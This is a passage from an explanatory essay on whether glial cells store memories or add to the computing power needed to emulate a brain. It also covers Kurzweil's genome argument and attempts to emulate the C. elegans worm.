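The group ran two simulations. One stored 25 small images and recovered them. The other, which used no symmetry, learned to fill in pictures with about 40 per cent of their pixels missing. The simulations show that such a network can complete patterns, even without symmetry. They don't test the predicted capacity or whether an astrocyte could learn the necessary connections.

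### Telling storage from control

Kozachkov and colleagues suggest testing their theory by stopping calcium from diffusing inside astrocytes, which should impair recall. It probably would, but this wouldn't show that astrocytes store memories, because anything else that stopped them from helping neurons would impair recall too. Researchers have already impaired recall by suppressing calcium in astrocytes in the amygdala, and they explain the result without any storage in astrocytes. A better test would measure calcium passing between individual astrocyte branches before and after learning. If different memories changed different connections between branches, and reversing one set of changes removed only the matching memory, the theory would have strong support.

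Jun Nagai, whose laboratory ran Dewa's study, told Brzostowicki that it is "too early to say astrocytes are part of the engram". He thinks they probably control how neurons access a memory. No experiment on astrocytes has yet matched those in which destroying or activating a few neurons removes or triggers a memory. Murphy-Royal adds that the astrocyte response Nagai's group found lasts no more than about two weeks, while a memory might last a lifetime. Ramirez would "bet the house" that astrocytes play a causal role in memory, but they could do so without storing anything.

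One proposed experiment is to label the astrocytes active during learning, then reactivate them while silencing the engram neurons. Murphy-Royal expects this to fail whether or not astrocytes store memories, because those neurons make the mouse freeze. If the mouse did freeze, it might be afraid without recalling the memory, so he would check whether it froze only in response to a cue it had learned to fear.

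A more decisive experiment would use two memories that are equally pleasant or unpleasant but call for different actions, such as turning left after one sound and right after another. Researchers would reverse the changes that learning one of them had made to the neurons and their synapses, leave the astrocytes unchanged, and let the neurons work normally again. If the mouse then turned the correct way without retraining, the astrocytes must have kept the missing information. The researchers would also need to reset the astrocytes and leave the neurons unchanged. If activating the neurons still produced the correct turn, as it still produced recall in the mice without NFIA, the astrocytes would be controlling access to a memory stored elsewhere.

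Nobody can do this yet. Viruses can now deliver genes to astrocytes with 90 to 95 per cent accuracy, so researchers could in principle control astrocytes and neurons separately in the same mouse. But the protein that Nagai's group uses to dampen astrocytes stays in the cells permanently, so researchers can't use it to tell whether astrocytes matter during learning, during sleep or at recall. Signals may also leak from a labelled astrocyte to its neighbours through gap junctions. Researchers also don't know how to reset what an astrocyte has learned, because nobody knows what physical form that would take.

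## What do the other non-neuronal cells contribute?

Most of the argument about glia concerns astrocytes. Oligodendrocytes also affect when spikes arrive, and microglia may affect which synapses survive, but neither effect requires the glia to compute anything.

### How myelin changes arrival times

An axon without myelin conducts slowly because current leaks out through its membrane and every stretch of membrane has to charge in turn. Myelin raises the membrane's electrical resistance and reduces the charge it stores. The axon's ion channels cluster in short gaps between the myelin sheaths, so the axon regenerates the spike only at these gaps, and the spike travels faster.

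Because dendrites respond most strongly to inputs that arrive together, this extra speed can matter a great deal. Suppose two axons, 10 and 20 millimetres long, lead to the same neuron and both conduct at 2 metres per second:

10 mm ÷ 2 m/s = 5 milliseconds

20 mm ÷ 2 m/s = 10 milliseconds

Suppose two spikes start at the same time but reach a neuron 5 milliseconds apart because one travels along a longer axon. If extra myelin doubled the speed of the spike in the longer axon, the two would arrive together. Myelin could therefore change what a neuron does without changing any synapse.

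Neuronal activity affects where myelin forms. Artificially changing how much axons fire alters the pattern of myelin in living animals, according to *Life-long oligodendrocyte development and plasticity*. *From synapse to sheath* reports that after a mouse learns a motor skill, some existing sheaths retract within two weeks, and new ones then form on newly active axons. Xin and Chan (2020), in *Myelin plasticity*, describe such changes as a form of plasticity in addition to changes at synapses.

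### Learning without new myelin

Oligodendrocyte precursors need the gene *Myrf* to mature. In 2014 McKenzie and colleagues deleted it from the precursors of adult mice, which cut the production of new oligodendrocytes to about a tenth of normal but left existing myelin intact. The mice then had to learn to run on a wheel with irregularly spaced rungs, which normally takes about a week. Across five experiments, the 32 mice without the gene ran more slowly on average than the 36 controls. A third of the controls ran further in a week than the best mouse without the gene.

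Both groups spent the same amount of time running, so motivation probably doesn't explain the difference. Mice that learned to use the wheel before losing the gene could still run on it afterwards, so mice need new oligodendrocytes to learn the skill but not to use it.

It is less clear that the mice needed new myelin. *Rapid production of new oligodendrocytes is required in the earliest stages* reports that mice made more immature oligodendrocytes within two and a half hours of starting on the wheel, and that blocking this impaired their learning almost as quickly. However, Pan, Mayoral and colleagues (2020) found in *Preservation of a remote fear memory requires new myelin formation* that new oligodendrocytes in the cortex took weeks to form mature myelin. They suggest that the immature cells may help in other ways, such as supplying axons with energy. The mice may instead have learned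 badly because they had already gone three weeks without new myelin when training began.

Pan's own experiment fits the myelin explanation better. Researchers shocked mice in a chamber and returned them to it one day and 30 days later. After one day, mice that couldn't make new oligodendrocytes froze about as much as controls. After 30 days, they spent less time frozen than controls, by 24 percentage points (11 mice in each group). When the researchers didn't block new oligodendrocytes until just before training, the gap at 30 days was 18 points (10 mice, 14 controls). These mice froze readily after another round of shocks, so they could still express fear.

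One day after training, the activity of neurons in the prefrontal cortex fell as a mouse began to freeze. By day 30, it rose in controls but still fell in mice without new oligodendrocytes. This suggests that new myelin helps the brain reorganise a memory over the weeks after learning.

Clemastine, a drug that promotes myelin, had the opposite effect on memory. Mice given it daily continued to freeze, while mice given injections without the drug gradually froze less. The drug made no difference in mice that couldn't form new oligodendrocytes, which is good evidence that it works through these cells. But it also made mice freeze more in a chamber that only resembled the original one. Like the extra astrocyte receptors in Dewa's mice, the added myelin seems to have made the fear longer-lasting and less precise.

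Steadman, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *Disruption of Oligodendrogenesis Impairs Memory Consolidation in Adult Mice*, found that mice made more oligodendrocytes and myelin as they learned to find a hidden platform in a pool of water. Preventing this impaired the consolidation of both that memory and a fear memory. Fear learning normally makes bursts of activity in the hippocampus and cortex more closely coordinated, but it did not do so in mice without new oligodendrocytes. The group proposes that small errors in the timing of spikes disrupt the coordination between the two regions. In a similar water maze, Rawlings-Mortimer and Johansen-Berg (2023), in *Rescue of Long-Term Spatial Memory by 7,8-Dihydroxyflavone in Mice with Reduced Oligodendrogenesis*, found that mice that made fewer new oligodendrocytes had poorer memory after 28 days. Giving the mice a drug after each training session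 restored their memory, and they also produced more of the cells.

The results differ from task to task. *Oligodendrocyte dynamics dictate cognitive performance outcomes of working memory training in mice* reports that mice without *Myrf* in their oligodendrocyte precursors failed to improve over eight or nine days in mazes that tested working memory, while controls improved steadily. But *Forelimb Motor Learning and Memory Consolidation Drives Distinct Oligodendrocyte Plasticity* reports that mice that made about 65 per cent fewer new oligodendrocytes performed better than controls at a forelimb task. New myelin therefore can't be a general aid to learning. The timing explanation could fit both results, since a change in arrival times might help one circuit and disrupt another, but these experiments did not measure when spikes arrived along individual axons.

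### Precursors that receive synapses

Oligodendrocyte precursors make up about 5 per cent of the cells in an adult mouse's central nervous system. Neurons form synapses with them, and when a neuron releases neurotransmitter at a synapse, the precursor's voltage changes much as another neuron's would.

These synapses might allow a precursor to detect which axons are active and need myelin. Precursors do respond to experience. After mice had spent four days with McKenzie's irregular wheel, about 40 per cent more of their precursors than usual were preparing to divide. After three weeks, the mice had about 50 per cent more new oligodendrocytes than mice without a wheel. There was no second increase when they got the wheel back after a week's break, so exercise alone doesn't explain the first one.

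But *From synapse to sheath* points out that deleting *Myrf* cannot show that the synapses cause the response. The deletion stops new oligodendrocytes from forming, no matter what prompts the precursors to mature. A direct test would remove the synapses but leave the precursors able to mature. If animals then learned normally, the precursors would have to be responding to something else, such as chemicals that active axons release into the surrounding fluid.

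### Do microglia prune synapses?

A young brain makes more synapses than it keeps. For over a decade, the usual account has been that microglia remove the surplus. Complement proteins, which mark bacteria for destruction elsewhere in the body, attach to weak synapses, and microglia then swallow those synapses. *Microglia across evolution* describes the evidence from mice that lack the complement protein C3 or the microglial receptor for it. These mice keep too many synapses, and inputs from the two eyes, which overlap at first, fail to separate properly.

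O'Keeffe, Booker and colleagues (2025), in *Typical development of synaptic and neuronal properties can proceed without microglia*, tested this account in mice that lack microglia throughout life. If microglia were essential for pruning, these mice should have had too many synapses. But the density of dendritic spines (the small bumps where most excitatory synapses form) was normal in the hippocampus two and four weeks after birth, and so were the signals at the synapses. By day 10, inputs from the two eyes had separated equally well in 12 mice without microglia and 9 controls.

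Results from the earlier mice may have been misleading because those mice lacked the complement genes in every cell, and complement also affects blood vessels, energy use and the movement of young neurons. Having abnormal microglia might also be more harmful than having none. Or other cells might take over when microglia are missing. Astrocytes can also swallow synapses, but O'Keeffe's group found no more synaptic material than usual inside them.

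A second study of mice with the same mutation, *Lifelong absence of microglia alters hippocampal glutamatergic networks*, also found normal numbers of synapses, but neurons in the hippocampus were harder to excite and received less input from a neighbouring area. *Activity-dependent synaptic competition and dendrite pruning in developing mitral cells* reviews several other negative results and concludes that early studies overstated microglia's role in removing synapses. That seems right for the circuits researchers have tested, though microglia may still do some of the pruning when present.

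Microglia also seem to affect myelin. In *Microglia regulate central nervous system myelin growth and integrity*, mice without microglia learned a spatial task largely normally and made the usual number of new oligodendrocytes. But six weeks later, they lacked the extra myelinated axons that trained mice normally have. The number of myelinated axons in each mouse didn't predict how well it adapted when the task changed, so it is unclear how the missing myelin would have affected the mice.

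### Restraining neurons and removing memories

In adults, microglia can restrain overactive neurons. *Surveilling microglia dampens neuronal activity* (Illes, Verkhratsky and Tang, 2021) summarises the mechanism that Badimon and colleagues reported in 2020. Active neurons release ATP, which draws microglia towards the neurons' synapses. Enzymes, including CD39 on the microglia, turn the ATP into adenosine, which makes the neurons less active. Adenosine has the same effect when astrocytes weaken synapses in the mouse hippocampus.

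*Role of microglia in brain development after viral infection* compares this feedback to the action of inhibitory neurons. The overall effect is similar, but an inhibitory neuron can act on particular cells within milliseconds, whereas adenosine has to build up in the fluid around a group of synapses. The brain may also have substitutes for microglia in this role. When O'Keeffe's group gave mice a drug that causes seizures, the 11 without microglia had seizures no sooner and for no longer than the 9 controls.

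Microglia may also contribute to forgetting. *The Role of Microglia in Perioperative Neuroinflammation and Neurocognitive Disorders* describes an experiment in which mice that were shocked in a chamber froze less there 35 days later than five days later. By day 35, their microglia contained more protein from synapses. Mice forgot less if the researchers killed the microglia with one drug or dampened their activity with another.

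Drugs of this kind can affect other cells, which makes a more targeted experiment by Wang and colleagues useful. *Complement Cascades and Brain Disorders* reports that mice made to produce extra amounts of a protein that blocks complement forgot less and reactivated more of the cells involved in the memory at recall. According to *Engram neurons*, stopping microglia from removing synapses also prevents the forgetting that occurs when new neurons join the hippocampus. These results make it likely that complement and microglia weaken some memories by removing synapses. Researchers could confirm this by watching microglia remove synapses between engram neurons and showing that losing those synapses weakens the memory.

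Young mice forget especially quickly. *Microglial activity during postnatal development is required for infantile amnesia in mice* links this to microglia too, but suggests they might act by remodelling the protein mesh around neurons as well as by removing synapses.

None of this requires microglia to store memories. If they remove synapses, any accurate map of the remaining synapses will already show the result. A model that has to keep learning would also need a rule for which connections to remove, and that rule could be much simpler than a microglial cell.

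### Human glia in mouse brains

Human astrocytes are larger than those of mice and have more branches, and calcium signals travel through them faster. In a 2013 study, Han and colleagues tested whether such differences affect learning. They injected human glial precursors into newborn mice whose weak immune systems would not reject the cells. By adulthood, large parts of the mice's forebrains contained human precursors and astrocytes. The human astrocytes had kept their larger size and connected to the mouse astrocytes through gap junctions.

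Synapses in the hippocampus of these mice strengthened more after intense activity. The mice also learned faster to fear a sound or a place, to find the exit from a maze and to notice when an object had moved. Mice that received precursors from other mice showed no improvement, so the transplant alone can't explain the result.

This is some of the best evidence that the properties of glia can affect how well an animal learns. But human and mouse glia differ in many ways, and the experiment doesn't show which difference matters. The researchers traced part of the effect to TNFα, a signalling molecule that increases the number of glutamate receptors at synapses. This would make learning faster without the glia processing any information about the task.

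The study also didn't test mice with glia from a chimpanzee or another large animal, so the benefit might not be specific to human glia. The mice still had mouse neurons and wiring, and learning to fear a sound more quickly falls far short of human intelligence.

### Does more glia mean more intelligence?

In 1985 Marian Diamond and colleagues compared samples of Albert Einstein's brain with samples from 11 other men. In one part of the parietal lobe, Einstein had significantly more glia per neuron. The researchers had compared four areas, though, and the difference was significant in only one. If there were no real differences and the four tests were independent, the chance of at least one falsely significant result at the usual 5 per cent threshold would be:

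1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19 per cent

Einstein is also a single case, so even a real difference in his brain could have had many causes besides his ability. Pinto-Duarte and colleagues point out that researchers would need to test whether people with high cognitive ability generally have more glia per neuron.

Comparisons between species seem to offer better support, because animals with bigger brains tend to have more glia per neuron. Pinto-Duarte's group explains this trend in the neocortex without referring to intelligence. Across the mammals studied, each cubic millimetre of neocortex contains about 21,000 glia. The number of neurons beneath each square millimetre of its surface is also roughly constant, at about 100,000. A thicker cortex therefore has more glia for the same number of neurons. Its thickness in millimetres is roughly the fourth root of the brain's weight, W, in grams:

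glia per neuron = 21,000 × W^(1/4) ÷ 100,000 = 0.21 × W^(1/4)

For a marmoset's brain of 9.4 grams, the formula gives 0.37 glia per neuron. For a human brain of 1,300 grams, it gives about 1.3, fairly close to the 1.5 that Plaza-Alonso and colleagues counted in one area. An elephant's brain weighs over 4,500 grams, so the formula gives at least 1.7. If this ratio determined intelligence, elephants would be more intelligent than people.

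The group thinks neurons in larger brains take up more room because they have to send signals farther. Thicker axons carry spikes faster, and a neuron with a thicker axon needs a larger cell body. Most glia work locally, so they don't need to grow as much. Neurons are therefore less densely packed in larger brains, while the density of glia stays about the same.

The data fit a fourth-root rule only loosely. The data for the whole neocortex come from six species, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the exponent runs from 0.05 to 0.3. Whatever the exact exponent, the human ratio is about what one would expect for a mammal with a brain of that size, so it isn't evidence that extra glia made people intelligent. Human glia could still differ in what they do, as Han's experiment suggests.

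### Spaced learning in kidney cells

People and animals usually remember more when they spread their practice out than when they do it all at once. In 2024 Nikolay Kukushkin and colleagues at New York University reported a similar effect in two lines of human cells grown in a dish, one of them from kidney tissue. They gave the cells a gene for a glowing protein, controlled by a switch that responds to CREB, a protein that helps turn on genes in neurons when lasting memories form. They then applied chemicals that activate some of the signalling pathways that learning activates in neurons.

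Four short pulses with gaps between them made the cells glow more strongly and for longer than one continuous pulse. The spaced pulses also activated CREB and ERK, an enzyme that helps activate CREB, more strongly and for longer. Blocking either one eliminated the advantage of spacing.

The experiment shows that a chain of chemical reactions inside a single cell can respond differently to spaced and continuous signals, without synapses or circuits. This makes sense because CREB and ERK are present in many kinds of cell, and neurons probably adapted machinery that already existed. The result suggests that part of the benefit of spaced practice could come from chemistry within each neuron, which a synapse model with a single fixed learning rate would miss.

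The kidney cells kept a trace of how the pulses had arrived, but the trace didn't represent anything in the outside world and the cells didn't use it to choose an action, so it isn't evidence that kidney cells think. In a neuron, the same reactions can change particular synapses in a circuit that controls behaviour.

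## Do glia raise the computing power needed?

Glia can change an animal's behaviour without adding much to the computing power needed to reproduce that behaviour. Carlsmith makes this distinction for every signal that a count of spikes at synapses leaves out. His estimate depends on whether modelling the signal would take much computation compared with the 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s he already allows for synapses.

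### The case for a small effect

AI Impacts' *Glial Signaling* (2015) concludes that glia may increase the brain's signalling capacity "by a small factor". One reason is that their signals are slow. In 1998 Newman and Zahs prodded glia in a rat's retina and watched waves of calcium spread at about 14 micrometres a second, roughly a million times slower than a spike. The waves affected nearby neurons, but the largest grew to only 0.4 millimetres across. A few glia can fire spikes, but they make up only 5 to 10 per cent of the cells.

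Carlsmith also argues that the brain has about as many glia as neurons, so if the average glial cell took as much computing as the average neuron, including glia would probably raise the total by less than a factor of two.

Both sources also argue from energy use. Zhu, Qiao and colleagues (2012), in *Quantitative Imaging of Energy Expenditure in Human Brain*, estimated that a non-neuronal cell uses about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron. If glia could do most of the brain's computing with so little energy, one would expect the brain to have evolved far more of them.

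Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith interviewed, thought glia would raise the computing power needed by "a factor of two" (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019*). He thought this would hardly matter because existing estimates might be wrong by many orders of magnitude. His own low and high estimates for the brain differed by a factor of around ten billion. At the pace Kurzweil assumes, this doubling would delay Kurzweil's forecast by about a year.

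Doubling the computing power is enough only if modeling a glial cell takes no more than modeling a neuron, and cell counts can't establish that. An astrocyte might do separate work at each synapse it touches, so the computing power needed to model it could depend on the number of those synapses.

### Two million synapses per astrocyte?

Reviews often say that a human astrocyte covers about two million synapses. The 2025 review *On astrocyte-neuron interactions* gives this as the typical number, compared with about 56,000 for an astrocyte in the mouse striatum, a region involved in movement and reward.

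Nobody counted the two million. Oberheim, Takano and colleagues (2009), in *Uniquely Hominid Features of Adult Human Astrocytes*, give it as the top of a range that starts at 270,000. They found that astrocytes in human cortex were 2.55 times as wide as those in rodents, which makes their volume about 16.5 times as large. They then combined this with the volumes other researchers had reported for rodent astrocytes and with the density of synapses in human cortex. For the smallest volume reported in rodent cortex:

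14,700 cubic micrometres × 16.5 × 1.1 synapses per cubic micrometre ≈ 270,000 synapses

The largest astrocyte volume from rodent cortex gives a figure of about 420,000. The figure exceeds a million only with the volume of the much bigger astrocytes in the rodent hippocampus, although the human cells came from the cortex.

Two million can't be the average for the whole brain, because there aren't enough synapses. AI Impacts puts the total at 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴:

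(1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴) ÷ (2 × 10⁶) = 90 to 160 million astrocytes

Carlsmith cites estimates that astrocytes make up 20 to 40 per cent of glia, or roughly 17 to 34 billion cells, though he warns that these estimates may be unreliable. Oberheim's group found that neighbouring astrocytes in human cortex overlap only slightly, so most synapses lie within a single astrocyte's territory. For the average astrocyte to cover two million synapses, each synapse would have to lie within more than a hundred territories.

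A small block of tissue leads to the same conclusion. Shapson-Coe, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex and found about 150 million synapses. If each astrocyte covered two million synapses of its own, that would be enough for only 75 astrocytes. But the block contained about 57,000 cells, with twice as many glia as neurons, so it probably held thousands of astrocytes. Oberheim's group assumed seven times as many synapses per cubic millimetre, but even that number would be enough for only 550 astrocytes.

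Dividing the brain's synapses evenly among 17 to 34 billion astrocytes gives about 5,000 to 19,000 each. The average in grey matter is probably higher, because astrocytes in white matter touch few or no synapses. The estimate of total synapses may also be too low. But neither error is likely to raise the average close to two million.

### Counting contacts instead of cells

If astrocytes' territories barely overlap, the number of contacts between astrocytes and synapses can't be much larger than the number of synapses, however many contacts each astrocyte has. So one can estimate the computing power needed without deciding how much a whole astrocyte needs.

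The following calculation is an illustration, not a published estimate. It allows one astrocyte contact for each of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, updates each contact once a second, and spends 1 to 10 FLOPs per update:

Low: 10¹⁴ contacts × 1 update per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

High: 10¹⁵ contacts × 1 update per second × 10 FLOPs = 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

Both results are within Carlsmith's range for synapses, but glia could still more than double the total. Adding 10¹⁶ to his upper figure of 10¹⁷ raises it by a tenth, while adding 10¹⁴ to his lower figure of 10¹³ raises it elevenfold. Leaving out glia therefore matters more if synapses need very little computing. Even an elevenfold increase would delay the forecast by only about three years at Kurzweil's pace.

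Carlsmith's estimate may already include some of the computation that glia do. He lists interactions with glia among the influences on plasticity, and he allows up to 100 FLOPs per spike for learning. If an astrocyte's main effect is to strengthen or weaken synapses, adding its computation separately would count some of it twice.

One update a second may be too few. Carlsmith cites a 2018 study by Stobart and colleagues in which calcium rose in some astrocyte branches about 120 milliseconds after neurons responded. In another experiment, a single stimulus to a nerve terminal caused a local rise in calcium. The retinal waves AI Impacts describes are therefore a poor guide to the fastest signals in astrocytes. Simulating these faster signals might require about ten updates a second.

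| Assumption changed, with the others kept the same | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| None | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ |
| Ten updates a second | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ |
| A thousand updates a second | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
| 1,000 FLOPs per update, to follow the chemistry at each contact | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Each contact affected by 9,000 others, at two FLOPs per link | 2 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10¹⁹ |

The last row is based on Kozachkov and colleagues' mathematical model of astrocyte memory. It uses the number of connections the model would need for 1,000 neurons to store nine million patterns. This scenario would also require storing about 10¹⁸ connection strengths or more, thousands of times the number of synapses. If astrocytes worked that way, both the computing and the memory estimates would be far too low, but nobody has found such connections in a real astrocyte.

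### Slow signals that affect fast ones

Slow signals can change the effects of fast ones. Eve Marder told Carlsmith that neuroscientists separate fast and slow processes partly because their experiments and models are limited, but that the two interact in the brain. A program may therefore need to simulate astrocytes even for a task that takes less than a second, because their earlier activity may have changed the synapses the task uses.

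This kind of interaction can still require little computation. Suppose adenosine from astrocytes halves the strength of 100,000 synapses for 20 seconds. A program could change all the stored weights when the adenosine arrives and restore them when it clears, which takes 200,000 operations. If each synapse received one spike a second, the program would handle two million spikes in those 20 seconds. At one FLOP per spike, the adenosine would add about 10 per cent to the computation. At 0.1 spikes a second, the lowest rate Carlsmith allows, it would double the computation.

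This works because one chemical affects all the synapses in the same way and changes only twice. If each synapse had its own level of adenosine that rose and fell continuously, the program would have to keep recalculating the weights, and the computing power needed would be closer to the figure in the table.

### What energy use can and can't show

The figure of 3 per cent is less secure than it looked, because Zhu's group assumed that a cell of a given type uses about the same energy in grey matter as in white matter. But astrocytes in grey matter have to remove what active synapses release, which most white-matter glia do not have to do.

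Barros (2022) argues in *How expensive is the astrocyte?* that earlier energy budgets missed much of this work. When neurons fire, potassium builds up outside them, and astrocytes use energy to pump it in. Counting that energy more than triples the estimate for astrocytes, which then use as much energy per gram as neurons. In imaging studies described in *Astrocytic and neuronal accumulation of elevated extracellular K+*, glia account for 20 to 25 per cent of the cortex's oxygen-based energy production. Plaza-Alonso and colleagues counted 2.3 non-neuronal cells per neuron in one area of human cortex. At that ratio, the average non-neuronal cell would use 11 to 14 per cent as much energy as a neuron, about four times Zhu's figure.

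The matter isn't settled, and *Metabolic interactions in the brain*, a 2026 review, still puts astrocytes' share of the brain's energy use at only 5 to 15 per cent. If Barros is right, the extra energy goes on pumping potassium, which a model might reproduce with a simple rule. His finding weakens the case that glia compute little, but it isn't evidence that they compute a lot.

Energy use is also a poor guide to the cost of a model, as Carlsmith acknowledges. Diffusion is an extreme case, because molecules drift through the fluid between cells without the brain spending any energy to move them. Suppose a program divided the brain's volume, about 10¹⁵ cubic micrometres, into cubes one micrometre wide and tracked one chemical in each. For a small molecule that diffuses at 300 square micrometres a second, a standard method needs about 1,800 time steps a second to stay accurate. At ten FLOPs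 per cube per step:

10¹⁵ cubes × 1,800 steps × 10 FLOPs ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

With cubes ten micrometres wide, the program would have a thousandth as many cubes and need a hundredth as many steps:

10¹² cubes × 18 steps × 10 FLOPs ≈ 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

Kording suggested that ten micrometres might be about the distance over which concentrations even out quickly enough for a model to use an average. But at the density Shapson-Coe's group found, a cube ten micrometres on a side holds about 150 synapses. If astrocytes affect those synapses differently, an average would lose the differences, and the model would need either a finer grid or a simpler rule for each synapse.

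### What the newer experiments change

Carlsmith expected other signals to add little because each was slower than ordinary signalling between neurons, less precise, less common, or less clearly relevant to what the brain does. The astrocyte experiments published in 2025 and 2026 mainly weaken the last of these reasons. They show that astrocytes help control when a zebrafish gives up and how strongly a mouse expresses fear. Carlsmith knew of the first zebrafish study, from 2019, but not of the later work on the chemistry involved or on mammals.

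The same experiments tend to support his arguments about speed and precision, because most of the effects took seconds or longer, and the response to norepinephrine in slices of mouse brain spread through nearly every astrocyte in view.

The astrocyte networks that Cooper and colleagues traced across mouse brains add connections that a count of synapses leaves out, but whether they raise the computing power needed depends on what they carry. If the networks only distribute fuel, a machine with a reliable power supply could do without them. If they carry signals by diffusion alone, a program would rarely have to update them. If they carry fast, separate messages to particular cells, simulating them would take more computing power, but the experiments provide no evidence of that.

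### Cheap to compute, hard to find out

A mechanism can be essential even if it takes almost no computing. A program could keep the zebrafish's running total of failed swims with about two operations a second. Without that total or an equivalent, a simulated fish would keep struggling, however fast the computer.

Biologists still had to go one step at a time to trace the chemical route behind that total. They couldn't assume the answer would hold for another animal, since the last step is different in the mouse hippocampus. The work on fruit flies suggests that testing one chemical at a time could also give the wrong rule.

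When mechanisms interact, the number of possibilities grows quickly. If a model depended on 20 yes-or-no facts about glia, and getting any one of them wrong spoiled its behaviour, there would be 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations to try. Each version might need little computing power, but researchers would still need experiments to rule out most of them.

This matters most to anyone who wants to copy a brain, as in Merkle's fallback plan or Kurzweil's hope of getting software from scans. An accurate copy would need the right rules for glia even if following them added only a few per cent to the hardware needed. People who build a machine to do the same tasks by other means need not follow those rules. If a task requires giving up after repeated failure, they can program a counter or train a network until it develops one, without knowing that fish use calcium and adenosine to do this.

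## Can a nervous system be reproduced from its wiring diagram?

Researchers have tried to copy all or part of the nervous systems of worms, flies, fish and rodents. Before most of those attempts, Kurzweil and his critics argued about how complicated a brain's design could be.

### Does the genome limit the design?

Kurzweil argues that the design of the brain can't contain more information than the genome that produces it. Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, attacks the version that reached the press in 2010:

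3 billion base pairs × 2 bits = 6 billion bits, or about 800 million bytes

After removing repetition: 50 million bytes

Half of that for the brain: 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code

Kurzweil has used other figures, such as 23 million bytes in Edge's *One Half an Argument*. He accepts that an adult brain is far more complex, and estimates in the same exchange that just listing its connections would take a million times more information than the genome contains. He thinks the genome specifies processes that start from random wiring and then organise themselves. On this view, the brain's design is about a billion times simpler than the brain, as he puts it in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*.

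PZ Myers, a biologist, replied that the genome doesn't contain the brain's design. It holds molecular tools, and the brain emerges as billions of cells use them while responding to each other and to their surroundings. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids, which would take up about 12 bytes of Kurzweil's code. Biologists couldn't work out what RHEB does from its sequence, so they had to alter it and measure what happened to other proteins.

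Kurzweil replied that he meant the sum as a measure of complexity, not as a method for reverse-engineering the brain. He also said that the genome limits only the information in the brain "prior to the brain's interaction with its environment". Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) rejected this qualification as a misunderstanding of how brains develop. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, compared the argument to counting the transistors in an Intel chip and concluding that all the software run on it must be equally simple.

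That comparison works for what a person learns, because that information comes from outside, but Kurzweil had already excluded learning. He is also right that cells following fixed rules add no information in the technical sense, however intricate the result. A program of a few lines can print a million digits of π, and the digits contain no more information than the program and the number of digits to print.

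A short program that prints a million digits of π still needs a computer to run on. Similarly, the genome needs a living cell and the conditions inside an embryo, which Kurzweil's calculation leaves out. Knowing that a short program exists also doesn't help much in finding it. Someone given the digits who had never heard of π might search for a very long time. The argument makes it plausible that the newborn brain has a compact description, but it doesn't show when anyone will find one.

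Kurzweil also argued that the brain is repetitive, with a module of four types of neuron occurring about ten billion times in the cerebellum and a more complicated one about a billion times in the cortex. Myers agreed that the cortex repeats similar elements, but said that each of its pyramidal neurons is unique and that the differences matter.

### Allen's complexity brake

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued in *MIT Technology Review* that the singularity would not arrive by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, he reasoned that human-level AI needs software, which people could get by understanding the brain, duplicating it or building something equivalent from scratch. He thought a "complexity brake" would slow both understanding the brain and building an equivalent from scratch, because the more scientists understand, the more complicated the next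 level turns out to be. He also thought that major discoveries about the brain, such as long-term potentiation, arrive irregularly rather than at an exponential pace.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that if every circuit were as distinctive as Allen suggested, the brain's design would need trillions of bytes, far more than the genome contains. This reply repeats the genome argument and has the same gap.

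AI Impacts notes that Allen didn't measure how fast brain science was progressing or how far it had to go. Myers had made the same complaint about Kurzweil, who gave no baseline for the exponential growth he claimed. Without those measurements, neither side could establish a date.

Allen's objection to duplication is easier to test. He said that even a good scan would not be enough, because someone would still have to know how each scanned part behaves.

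### What counts as an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between a simulation and an emulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, down to some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

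One assessment of existing brain models defines a model as "whole-brain" if it includes at least 90 per cent of the neurons. It scored the models on ten features, such as plasticity and accuracy of the wiring. No model did well on all ten, and some features were missing from every model.

### The worm

Biologists published the wiring diagram of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, in 1986 after 15 years of work. They traced neurons with coloured pens on printed electron microscope images, and combined images from several worms. The diagram, or connectome, contained about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions.

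Forty years later, nobody has a working emulation of the worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has a model that can crawl. Its simulated neurons drive the muscles, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that the body sends no signals back to the neurons, so the simulated worm can't respond to what it touches or smells. Researchers had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project had to use values from other animals for some of the others.

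BAAIWorm, from 2024, closes that loop. It has 136 neurons with detailed branches, 96 muscles and a simulated environment, and it zigzags towards an attractive chemical as a real worm does. But the wiring diagram doesn't show how strong each synapse is, or even whether it excites or inhibits, so the designers adjusted these properties until the correlations between the neurons' activity roughly matched those in recordings. Many other settings might have fitted equally well, so the model shows that a network with this wiring can produce the behaviour, but not that the worm produces it the same way. The model also covers less than half of the worm's neurons and only one kind of behaviour.

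Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the wiring diagram. The networks predicted the worms' neural activity about 20 seconds ahead. Error fell steadily as the data grew. If that trend continued, predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

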